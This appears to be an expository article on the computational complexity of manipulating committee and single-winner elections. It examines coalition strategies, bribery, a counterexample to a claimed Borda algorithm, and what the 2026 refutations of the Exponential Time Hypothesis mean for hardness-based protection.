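The coalition could also name a committee S that satisfies all its members. It would still have to check that S outscores every unsatisfactory committee, and there may be exponentially many of them. The problem is therefore to decide whether there are ballots and a committee S such that S outscores *every* unsatisfactory committee. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either.

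This is only an upper bound on the difficulty, so the problem might still be in NP. Yang raises a similar possibility for an organiser who adds or removes voters under PAV and CC, but leaves the question open. Yang's hardness proofs for coalitions do not cover these two rules. The coNP-hardness results don't settle whether the coalition's problem is in NP, because Yang's coalition is told the current winning committee at the start.

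The table lists the results from Aziz and colleagues and from Yang, along with earlier results on finding the winners. A dash means that neither paper proves a result.

| Rule | Find the winners | Secure a seat for one candidate | Elect an exact committee | Give every manipulator more approved winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| SAV | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
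| RAV | polynomial | NP-hard | – | – |
| PAV | NP-hard | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | – |
| CC | NP-hard | coNP-hard | – | – |
| MAV | NP-hard | NP-hard | – | NP-hard |

### Paying voters to move a candidate up

An outsider can also interfere with an election by paying voters to change their ballots. In shift bribery, voters rank the candidates, and each voter charges a price for moving a candidate p up by a given number of places. The briber has a fixed budget and wants p to belong to at least one winning committee. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2016) found in *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Committee Elections* that extra seats make shift bribery computationally harder under some rules but not others.

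Shift bribery can be solved in polynomial time under SNTV and Bloc, as it can for approval-type scoring with one seat. A bribe gains the preferred candidate p a point only if it moves p into a voter's approved places, which pushes out exactly one rival. The briber guesses p's final score and finds the cheapest way to bring each rival above that score down to it. Because each bribe takes a point from only one rival, the briber can leave the k−1 most expensive rivals ahead of p, where k is the number of seats, and bring down the rest. If p still falls short of the guessed score, the briber buys the missing points from the cheapest remaining voters.

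Under k-Borda, which elects the k candidates with the highest Borda scores, moving the preferred candidate p up a voter's ranking takes a point from every candidate p passes. Shift bribery under Borda is NP-hard even with one seat, but in that case it is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the total number of places p moves. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that for committees the problem is W[1]-hard for the same parameter.

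The difference arises because p must catch every rival to win a single seat, but can leave k−1 of them ahead when there are k seats. The briber therefore has to choose whom to catch, and the proof uses this choice to encode Clique. The candidates are p and N people with equal scores, and there are N − h + 1 seats, so p must catch at least h people. For each friendship, one ballot ranks the two friends at the top and p well below them. The budget is just enough to move p to the top of h(h−1)/2 of these ballots, and each move lowers both friends' scores by one point.

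After these moves, p is still h−1 points below the people's starting score, so at least h people must have lost h−1 points each. For h = 3, the briber can pay for three ballots, which take away six points in total. Three people can lose two points each only if those ballots represent the three friendships among them.

Under the Chamberlin–Courant rules for ranked ballots, shift bribery is NP-hard even if the preferred candidate p may not move at all, because finding the winners is already NP-hard. Greedy versions of these rules add one candidate at a time, and their winners are easy to compute, but shift bribery is still W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of places p moves. Pushing one candidate out of the approved places on a single ballot can change who wins an early seat, and all later choices depend on that seat. With one seat, the greedy rule for approval-type scores elects the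 highest scorer, and shift bribery can be solved in polynomial time.

### How few changes alter a committee

In *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) studied how many approvals must be added, removed or moved to change the set of winning committees. The changes can be made on any ballots and any different result counts, so this number measures how close an election was. A coalition's task is harder because it can change only its own members' ballots and needs a result they prefer.

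Finding the smallest number of changes takes polynomial time under AV and SAV. For example, if AV has a single winning committee, the number of approvals to add is the gap in approvals between the weakest winner and the strongest loser. The problem is NP-hard for PAV and CC, where even checking that the result has changed appears intractable. It is NP-complete for RAV, greedy CC, and Phragmén's sequential rule. Under Phragmén's rule, voters receive money at a constant rate, and a candidate wins a seat once their supporters together have one unit to pay for it.

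A single change to a ballot can replace an entire committee under all five of these rules. Suppose the nine voters who each approve one a and one b vote sincerely, and a tenth voter approves only b₁. With three seats, PAV and CC elect the three b's, which score 10. If the tenth voter approves a₁ instead, the three a's win. Under AV, moving one approval replaces at most one member.

SAV is as easy to compute as AV but can be much less stable. Suppose there are three seats, one voter approves a₁, a₂ and a₃, and another approves b₁, b₂ and b₃. All six candidates have 1/3 of a point, so the three a's are one of the tied committees. If the first voter also approves b₁, each a drops to 1/4 and the three b's win outright. Moving an approval from one candidate to another keeps the ballot the same size, so under SAV it changes only those two candidates' scores and replaces at most one committee member.

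Faliszewski and colleagues also considered random errors. For AV, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that counts the ways to add a given number of approvals without changing the result. This count gives the probability that random additions would change the result. For SAV, the same count is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

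## Counting how many winners a coalition can replace

A coalition may want to remove members of a winning committee without caring who replaces them. In *The Geometry of Coalition Power*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked how many of the k current winners a coalition of r manipulators can replace under a scoring rule. They call this number the maximum displacement, and they count a replacement only if it succeeds however ties are broken.

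Replacing as many winners as possible is a special case of maximising total utility. If the coalition values every current loser at 1 and every current winner at 0, a committee's value is the number of newcomers on it. The polynomial-time algorithm for total utility therefore solves the problem under ℓ-Bloc, and Meir and colleagues' method for 0/1 utilities solves it for a single manipulator under any scoring rule. Guo and colleagues wrongly claim to have a fast, exact method for coalitions of any size under Borda and similar rules, though parts of their method are sound.

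### Strongest losers, weakest winners

If a coalition can replace d winners, it can do so by electing the d losers with the highest honest scores and removing the d winners with the lowest. Suppose its ballots elect one loser but not a stronger one. If every manipulator swaps the two on their ballot, the stronger loser finishes at least as high as the weaker one did before, so the coalition replaces at least as many winners. The same argument applies to the choice of winners to remove, so the coalition needs to consider only one set of targets for each d.

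Similar swaps show that every manipulator can put the d losers in the top d places and the d winners in the bottom d. The coalition only has to decide the order within each group.

Guo and colleagues then look for a cutoff score B such that all d losers finish with at least B points and all d weak winners with at most B − 1. This guarantees d newcomers, however the manipulators rank the other candidates. If fewer than d newcomers won seats, at least one of the weak winners would keep a seat. But all d losers finished ahead of that candidate, so they would have seats too, which is a contradiction.

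For a given B, lifting the losers and holding down the winners are separate tasks because they use different places on the ballots. A higher cutoff makes it harder to lift the losers and easier to hold down the winners. The algorithm finds the highest cutoff at which the coalition can lift the losers and the lowest at which it can hold down the winners. The coalition can replace d winners exactly when the first cutoff is at least as high as the second.

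### Adding up the points

Suppose four honest voters fill three seats under Borda. Candidates a, b and c win with 14, 12 and 11 points, while x, y and z have 9, 8 and 6. Two manipulators want to replace all three winners.

The top three places on each ballot are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, so the coalition's two ballots can give at most 10 points to any one loser, 18 to any two combined and 24 to all three. With a cutoff of 15, z needs 9 points, y needs 7 and x needs 6. The running totals are 9, 16 and 22, all within the limits. With a cutoff of 16, they need 25 points in total, which exceeds the limit of 24.

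The bottom three places are worth 2, 1 and 0, so two ballots that rank the three winners there give them 6 points in total. With a cutoff of 15, a can receive at most 0 points, b at most 2 and c at most 3, a total of only 5. The cutoff must therefore be at least 16, but the losers can't reach a cutoff above 15, so two manipulators cannot replace the whole committee.

The two manipulators can replace two winners. Any cutoff from 14 to 17 works for replacing b and c with x and y. If one manipulator votes x, y, a, z, c, b and the other votes y, x, a, z, c, b, then a, x and y win. A third manipulator would be enough to replace all three winners.

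In general, let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ ... ≥ p_m be the points for each place. Sort the losers' needs from largest to smallest as b₁, ..., b_d, and the points the winners can safely receive from smallest to largest as u₁, ..., u_d. For every t from 1 to d, the coalition must satisfy

b₁ + ... + b_t ≤ r(p₁ + ... + p_t)

and

u₁ + ... + u_t ≥ r(p_m + ... + p_{m−t+1}).

These are called prefix-sum inequalities because each one sums the first entries of a sorted list. Checking them takes on the order of d log d steps, and searching for the largest d takes about k(log k)² log(rm) steps.

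A coalition must satisfy these inequalities to succeed. For rules whose scores fall in equal steps, Guo and colleagues also claim the converse, that some set of ballots produces any list of whole-number totals that satisfies the inequalities and uses all the available points. If the steps are larger than 1, the totals must also leave the right remainder when divided by the step size. For Borda, the step size is 1, so the inequalities alone are supposed to be enough.

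### Totals that no ballots can produce

The converse fails even for one ballot. If the ballot gives three targets 2, 1 and 0 points in some order, the totals 1, 1 and 1 satisfy every inequality, since 1 ≤ 2, 2 ≤ 3 and 3 = 3, but no ranking gives all three targets 1 point.

The inequalities can all hold even when the manipulators cannot replace the whole committee. Suppose two honest voters rank six candidates a, x, c, z, b, y and b, y, c, z, a, x. Then a, b and c have 6 points each and take the three seats, while x, y and z have 4 each. With one manipulator and a cutoff of 8, each loser needs 4 points and each winner can receive 1, so all the inequalities hold. But even if the manipulator ranks the three losers first, they finish with 9, 8 and 7 points and the winners finish with 8, 7 and 6 in some order, so one current winner keeps a seat.

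For a single ballot, it is enough to compare the largest need with the largest score, the second-largest need with the second-largest score, and so on. With two ballots, the scores each target receives must together meet its need. For example, suppose each ballot gives six targets the scores 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the required totals are 7, 7, 7, 3, 3 and 3.

| Number of targets | Sum of their required totals | Most that two ballots can give |
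|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 | 21 | 24 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 27 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 |

Every inequality holds, and the totals use exactly the 30 points available. The target that gets 0 points from the first ballot cannot reach 7, so its total must be 3, all from the second ballot. The target that gets 4 points from the first ballot already exceeds 3, so its total must be 7, and it also needs 3 points from the second ballot. But the second ballot gives 3 points to only one candidate, so both targets cannot get the points they need.

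The mistake is in the proof in Appendix G, which builds the scores in layers. For a ballot worth 2, 1 and 0, the first layer gives one point to each of two targets, and the second layer gives another point to one of those two. The inequalities guarantee layers with the right totals, but they don't guarantee that the second point goes to a target that already has the first. To produce scores of 1, 1 and 1, the first layer would have to give points to two targets and the second layer to the third.

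At this step, Guo and colleagues rely on a "multilevel" extension of the Gale–Ryser theorem, which concerns tables of 0s and 1s with given row and column sums. The ordinary theorem handles one layer per ballot. The examples above show that the extension is false in the form they use. They do not appear to have published a correction.

Their general formula for limiting the points that winners receive contains a separate error that makes it too strict. Suppose two ballots each give three winners 2, 1 and 0 points. If the ballots rank the three in opposite orders, each winner receives exactly 2 points, yet the formula rejects a limit of 2 points per winner. A corollary for Borda includes the correct inequalities but presents them as equivalent to the faulty formula.

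### Replacing a whole committee is NP-hard under Borda

A polynomial-time algorithm that decides exactly whether two ballots can produce a given set of point totals would solve Permutation Sum, the NP-complete problem that Davies and colleagues used to prove that manipulating Borda is hard for two manipulators. Guo and colleagues argue that such hardness results do not conflict with theirs, because a coalition that only counts replacements is not trying to elect a particular candidate. But the coalition must still arrange its points into valid ballots, and a similar reduction shows that this can be just as hard.

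Take a Permutation Sum problem with h numbers X₁, ..., X_h, each between 2 and 2h, that add up to h(h+1). Construct a Borda election with h seats and 2h + 1 candidates, where B is a suitable constant:

| Candidates | Honest score |
|---|---|
| Current winners w₁, ..., w_h | B − 1 − 2(j − 1) for w_j |
| Losers o₁, ..., o_h | B − 2h − X_i for o_i |
| Weak candidate z | less than B − 4h |

The pairs of ballots that Davies and colleagues use can produce these scores, with z again as the harmless candidate. Suppose two manipulators want to replace all h winners. By the swap argument, they can aim to elect the h losers o₁, ..., o_h and ignore z.

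The top h places on a ballot are worth 2h down to h + 1 points. If the losers get all of these places on both ballots, their final scores average B, the highest average they can reach. The winners get at least the points from the bottom h places, which bring their average to B − 1, so at least one winner finishes with B − 1 or more. Every loser must therefore finish with at least B, and since their average is at most B, each must finish with exactly B.

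Loser o_i then gets exactly 2h + X_i points from the two ballots. Subtracting h from each score leaves two orderings of 1 to h whose i-th entries add up to X_i. Conversely, if two such orderings exist, the manipulators can use them for the losers, put z in the middle place and give each w_j j − 1 points on both ballots. Every loser then finishes with B points and every winner with B − 1.

Deciding whether two manipulators can replace an entire committee under Borda is NP-complete when the number of seats is not fixed. With one seat, the problem is easy because the coalition only has to stop the current winner from winning. For any constant number of seats, it is still solvable in polynomial time, because the coalition can tabulate, one ballot at a time, every combination of totals its targets can reach.

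The six-target example fits this construction if we add 1 to each score on both ballots, which makes the totals 9, 9, 9, 5, 5 and 5. The resulting 13-candidate election for six seats passes all the prefix-sum tests, but two manipulators cannot replace all six winners.

Guo and colleagues conjecture that counting replacements becomes NP-hard only when enough of the coalition's ballots use different step sizes. The reduction uses ordinary Borda ballots, which all use the same step size, so the conjecture is false unless P = NP. Some cases with two manipulators may still be easy. Davies and colleagues mention Nordh's conjecture that Borda manipulation takes polynomial time when every rival has a different gap to fill. In the six-target example, however, the totals repeat.

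### Why the experiments missed the error

Guo and colleagues compared their method with an exhaustive search in 1,200 random elections under several scoring rules, and the two agreed every time. These elections had at most two manipulators and seven candidates, so the coalition could never replace more than three winners. The six-target example needs at least twelve candidates.

With two Borda ballots and three targets, the method is always correct. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the only totals that satisfy the inequalities are (4, 2, 0), (4, 1, 1), (3, 3, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 2), and two ballots can produce each of them. If the targets take the top three places, every total increases by the same constant.

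A search with one manipulator could have found the error, as the election with scores of 6 and 4 shows. Such a failure occurs only in elections with six or seven candidates whose scores are very close, and a random sample may not have included one. The program may also have used a different test from the one in the paper.

### Where the method still works

The inequalities remain a fast way to rule out a replacement under any scoring rule, since no ballots will work if the inequalities fail at every cutoff. When they hold at some cutoff, the coalition still has to find the ballots.

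The inequalities are exact when ballots have only two score levels, because each ballot then has just one layer and the problem in Appendix G does not arise. Under ℓ-Bloc, the coalition can again assign its approvals in rotation. The method is also exact for replacing one or two winners under Borda, because the top two places have only two different scores, and so do the bottom two.

The error probably matters little in many of the larger experiments. Guo and colleagues generated elections with 1,000 honest voters whose rankings varied around a common order. The number of replaceable winners grew roughly in proportion to the coalition's size and hardly depended on how much the voters disagreed until their rankings were almost completely random.

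A calculation explains this growth. If the n honest voters nearly all agree, neighbouring candidates are about n points apart, so the d-th strongest loser is about (2d − 1)n points behind the d-th weakest winner. A coalition of r manipulators can close this gap by at most r(m − 1) points, by ranking that loser first and that winner last. With 400 candidates, a coalition 40% as large as the honest electorate can therefore replace at most about 80 winners.

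The reported results are close to this limit. In elections of that size, a method based on linear programming and random rounding replaced about 40 winners, roughly half as many as Guo and colleagues calculated with their own method. A greedy method replaced fewer than ten. The coalition's hardest task is raising the score of the weakest targeted loser far enough. The other inequalities leave plenty of room, so the points do not need the exact fit that the counterexamples require.

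## What worst-case hardness says about real elections

Unless P = NP, an NP-hardness proof rules out a fast method that works for every election, but a fast method could still work for nearly all of them. Guo and colleagues' test for replacing winners under Borda fails on some carefully built elections, but it gave the right answer in all 1,200 random ones they tried. Researchers have argued since 1989 about how well NP-hardness protects real elections from manipulation.

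### The case for hardness as protection

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick hoped that a voting rule open to manipulation in principle could still be safe in practice if finding a successful false ballot took too long. They accepted that their idea would be less useful in practice if there were good heuristics, which are methods that usually work but aren't guaranteed to.

In 1991 Bartholdi and Orlin made this case for the single transferable vote (STV), which was already in public use. They stressed that STV resists manipulation even when voters know one another's preferences. They extended the argument to a well-known flaw of STV, that ranking a candidate higher can make that candidate lose. Recognising when an election has this flaw is also NP-complete, so they thought voters would find it hard to exploit.

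A more modest argument is that computation is one of several obstacles to manipulation. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a voter who may not finish the calculation before the polls close, does not know how others will vote, and suspects them of strategising too. She could instead drive like-minded neighbours to the polls. The paper defines a rule's manipulation leverage as the number of extra copies of her honest ballot that she needs, in the worst case, to do at least as well as with her best false ballot. If manipulating takes more effort than bringing that many neighbours, she has no reason to lie.

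In one of their examples, with 101 voters and candidates a, b, c and d, the number of extra honest votes needed to match a manipulation depends heavily on the rule. If a voter whose true ranking is a, b, c, d votes honestly, d wins under both Borda and instant-runoff voting (STV for one seat). The voter can elect c under either rule by ranking c first. Under Borda, bringing two neighbours who honestly cast the same ranking also elects c, because d leads c by one point and each extra ballot gives c one point and d none. Under instant-runoff voting, d still wins with 23 such neighbours. The voter needs 100, enough for a majority, to be sure of a result at least as good, however the rule breaks ties.

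In general, the leverage of Borda is m − 2, regardless of the number of voters. With n honest voters, it is about n/2 under plurality and n under instant-runoff voting. For scoring rules that give the top two places equal points, such as ℓ-approval with ℓ ≥ 2, there may be no number of sincere ballots from like-minded voters that can match one strategic ballot. Suppose a and b have five approvals each, b wins ties, and one more voter prefers a to b but sincerely approves both. Adding copies of this sincere ballot keeps a and b tied, so b still wins. If the voter instead approves a and a candidate with no chance of winning, a wins.

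These numbers complicate the argument that hardness deters manipulation. A lone manipulator can find a false Borda ballot in polynomial time, but it is worth only a few honest votes. Under instant-runoff voting, the false ballot is harder to find but can be worth as much as doubling the electorate, so a manipulator has more reason to look for it. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats voters equally and allows any candidate to win can guarantee a leverage below m − 2 for all electorate sizes.

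### Methods that usually succeed

In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm argued that no reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate. Their method for finding a manipulation works when the coalition can make either of exactly two candidates win, under a mild condition. The condition is that, for any two candidates a and b, if the coalition can elect b at all, then ranking b first and a last on all its ballots must at least stop a from winning.

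The coalition starts with any set of ballots and notes the winner, a. It then tries each other candidate b in turn, ranking b first and a last on every ballot. When b is the other candidate the coalition can elect, the condition guarantees that a loses, so b wins because nobody else can. The search takes at most m vote counts. Conitzer and Sandholm gave reasons to expect that most manipulable elections meet both requirements, and found in simulations that most do under common rules.

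This result doesn't contradict NP-hardness, because the hard elections in the STV proof have many candidates with carefully adjusted scores, and a coalition is unlikely to meet anything like them by chance. Cryptographers need problems that are hard for randomly chosen keys, and they choose the keys themselves, but an election organiser has no such control over the ballots.

In 2010, Toby Walsh tested how hard STV is to manipulate in practice, with one seat and one manipulator. In almost all of the random and real elections he sampled, a computer could easily find a successful ballot or prove that none existed. An earlier exact algorithm by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang takes on the order of n × 1.62ᵐ steps for n voters and m candidates. For 1,000 voters and 20 candidates, that is about 15 million steps, far fewer than trying every ranking would take.

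For Borda, Davies and colleagues' Average Fit was almost as reliable in random elections.

### Coalitions of about the square root of n

A coalition's problem may also be easy because it is obvious whether the coalition can change the result. Xia and Conitzer proved in 2008 that, for a wide class of rules, the answer depends mainly on how the coalition's size compares with the square root of the number of honest voters.

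Their theorem covers generalized scoring rules. Under such a rule, each ballot contributes a fixed list of numbers, the lists are added together, and the winner depends only on how the entries of the sum compare in size. Borda, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs are all generalized scoring rules. So is STV, if the list has an entry for each combination of a candidate and a possible set of candidates already eliminated.

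Suppose there are n voters and a fixed number of candidates, and the honest voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. If the coalition has about nᵖ members with p below 1/2, the probability that it can change the result is at most on the order of n^(p − 1/2), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If p is between 1/2 and 1, the coalition can elect any candidate with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. This second result needs further conditions on the distribution, which hold for common rules when all rankings are equally likely.

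The square root comes from the size of random fluctuations. If 10,000 voters choose between two candidates by tossing coins, the winner's lead is typically about 100 votes. Ten more voters acting together decide the result in roughly 8% of such elections, 100 decide it in about 68%, and 300 in more than 99%. Nobody needs to lie when there are only two candidates, but the same arithmetic applies to close races among three or more.

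Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2013) proved that when a coalition has c√n members, the probability that it can manipulate successfully rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the constant c grows. The coin-tossing election shows the same pattern, with c = 0.1, 1 and 3 for its three coalitions. In contrast, random 3-SAT formulas change abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable as clauses are added, and the hardest formulas cluster around that change. Mossel and colleagues took the smooth transition in elections as a sign that coalitional manipulation may not be very hard in practice.

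When the coalition is much smaller than √n, where n is the number of voters, a program that always answers "the coalition cannot change the result" is nearly always right. When the coalition is much larger than √n, a program that always answers that it can is nearly always right. Hard cases can be common only when the coalition's size is on the order of √n. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) describes a later result by Xia for many standard rules. When all rankings are equally likely, the probability that at most B manipulators can change the result is proportional to B/√n until it levels off.

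However, elections are very close when all rankings are equally likely. If the honest voters lean towards one candidate, that candidate's expected lead grows in proportion to n, so as n grows, a coalition of a few times √n voters becomes too small to change the result.

### How much agreement protects each rule

In Durand's model, each voter adopts a shared ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Durand measures the share of elections in which some group of voters, of any size, could change their ballots to elect a winner they all prefer. This measure doesn't account for how hard it is to compute those changes.

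For each rule there is a critical value of θ. Below it, almost every large election is open to manipulation, and above it almost none is. The values for three common rules come from earlier work by Durand:

| Candidates | Plurality | Plurality with runoff | Instant-runoff voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0 |
| 5 | 23.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 28.6% | 14.9% | 0 |

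The plurality threshold, (m − 2)/(3m − 2), is the value of θ at which the leading candidate's vote share equals the share a coalition could give a rival. The candidate at the top of the shared ranking gets θ + (1 − θ)/m of the votes. Half of the voters with random rankings, or (1 − θ)/2 of all voters, prefer any given rival to that candidate and could all vote for the rival. With four candidates and θ = 20%, both shares are 40%.

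Under plurality with runoff, the coalition has to push the favourite out of the top two, so it must lift two rivals above the favourite instead of one. This lowers the threshold to (m − 3)/(5m − 3). Under instant-runoff voting, the threshold falls to zero. A candidate who has more than an average share of first places, however many of the others drop out, wins whatever a coalition does. Any θ above zero makes such a candidate almost certain to exist in a large enough electorate.

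The same method shows that maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze have the same threshold, and Durand found that their manipulation rates are very similar in data from Netflix and from FairVote, an American organisation that promotes ranked ballots. Yet manipulation is computationally easy under Schulze for a coalition of any size, NP-hard under maximin for two manipulators, and NP-hard under ranked pairs even for one. For these three rules, then, NP-hardness does not indicate how often a coalition could succeed. Instant-runoff voting is both hard to manipulate in the worst case and rarely manipulable in the model, but the proofs of these two results are unrelated.

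### What carries over to committees

All the results so far in this section, from Conitzer and Sandholm's method to the 2026 papers, concern single-winner elections. Guo and colleagues simulated coalitions in committee elections but did not ask which new committee would suit the coalition's members.

The argument from random fluctuations also applies to Bloc. Suppose 10,000 honest voters each approve ten of 50 candidates at random. Each candidate gets about 2,000 approvals, with a standard deviation of 40, so the strongest and weakest candidates are usually fewer than 200 approvals apart. A coalition of 300 more voters can therefore almost always elect any ten candidates if all its members approve those ten.

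In a single-winner election, a coalition this powerful has only 50 candidates to compare. In the multiwinner election, it has more than ten billion committees. Bredereck and colleagues proved that choosing among them is NP-hard if the coalition wants its least satisfied member to be as satisfied as possible. So a larger coalition may easily be able to elect the committee it chooses, yet find it hard to work out which committee is best. This choice could also be easy for typical utilities, but the theorems about single winners do not cover that question.

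Small committees offer little protection against manipulation. There are 15,504 ways to choose five people from a shortlist of 20. Under Bloc, ten manipulators can test each committee by approving all its members, checking whether it wins and adding up their utilities, which takes about a million steps in total. With 100 candidates and 20 seats, there are too many committees to check this way. The coalition could instead write the choice as an integer program, with one yes-or-no variable per candidate and one condition per manipulator. Software often solves programs with 100 such variables, but it isn't guaranteed to do so quickly.

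### What the hardness results rest on after October 2026

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as does OpenAI's algorithm. Anthropic's algorithm is deterministic and also counts the assignments that satisfy a formula. An internal Claude model found it, and the proof has a formal version in Lean, a proof-checking language. The result also refutes the strong form of ETH, which concerned formulas with longer clauses.

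No NP-hardness result about elections depends on either hypothesis. In theory, the new algorithms are faster at solving some of the problems that researchers used to prove manipulation hard. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) mentions Vertex Cover, which Yang reduced to a manipulation problem under approval voting. A faster algorithm for Vertex Cover does not give the coalition a faster way to manipulate, because the reduction only turns Vertex Cover problems into manipulation problems.

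OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect for now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound only tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Lance Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the search method that practical SAT solvers use. He also asks what, apart from breaking codes, people could do with P = NP that they cannot do by other means. That question is a more serious challenge than the refutation of ETH for anyone who relies on NP-hardness to protect elections.

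In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch repeats the informal reasons he gave two years earlier for believing that P ≠ NP. Many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, though he says this is not mathematical evidence. He finds it more persuasive that such an algorithm would solve every problem in NP quickly. He had no comparable reason for believing that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes roughly quadratic time, although most researchers believed that too. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the dispute about typical elections.

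The parameterized results need stronger assumptions. ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1], and researchers had asked whether the converse held. If it did, the refutation of ETH would make every problem in W[1], including Clique, fixed-parameter tractable. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) explains that a version of ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class contained in W[1]. The new algorithms therefore make every problem in M[1] fixed-parameter tractable, but nobody has shown that M[1] is all of W[1], and FPT ≠ W[1] remains a standard assumption.

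W[1]-hardness is evidence of intractability because FPT ≠ W[1] is believed, though not proven. Egalitarian ℓ-Bloc manipulation is W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of seats k, which is slightly stronger evidence. W[2] contains W[1], so FPT ≠ W[2] could hold even if FPT = W[1].

More precise bounds relied on ETH and have lost that basis. ETH implied that no algorithm can find s mutual friends among N people in time f(s) × N^o(s), so the exponent of N would have had to grow at least in proportion to s. Bredereck and colleagues' reduction from h teams produces an election in which r + k is on the order of h². Under ETH, the exponent for egalitarian ℓ-Bloc manipulation would therefore have had to grow at least in proportion to √(r + k). FPT ≠ W[1] implies only that the exponent cannot stay constant.

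Szeider has proposed a replacement, the k × k Clique Hypothesis, which Molter also discusses. The task is to choose one person from each of s rows of s people so that those chosen are all friends with one another (k in the name is the number of rows, here s). There are sˢ possible choices, and the hypothesis states that no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^o(s log s). If the hypothesis is true, the bound for Clique holds again, and so does the bound for manipulation, which depends on it. FPT ≠ W[1] would also follow.

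| Claim | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NP-hard manipulation problems have no polynomial algorithm | P ≠ NP | open, widely believed |
| Egalitarian ℓ-Bloc manipulation is not FPT for k | FPT ≠ W[2] | open, widely believed |
| It is not FPT for r + k | FPT ≠ W[1] | open, widely believed |
| Its exponent grows at least like √(r + k) | ETH | false |
| The same | k × k Clique Hypothesis | open, proposed in October 2026 |

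Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that a bound that followed from ETH may still be true. Some of these bounds are false, including one for Cluster Editing, which asks whether adding or removing at most s friendships can divide a network into separate groups of mutual friends. ETH implies that no algorithm can solve this problem in time 2^o(s) times a polynomial, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one that does.

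Progress on Clique has been more limited, since the exponent in the number of steps still grows in proportion to s, the number of mutual friends sought. According to *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), the best bound for multiplying matrices now gives an algorithm that takes about N^(3s/4) steps when s is divisible by 3. For 12 mutual friends, the number of steps grows like N⁹, whereas the number of possible groups grows like N¹².
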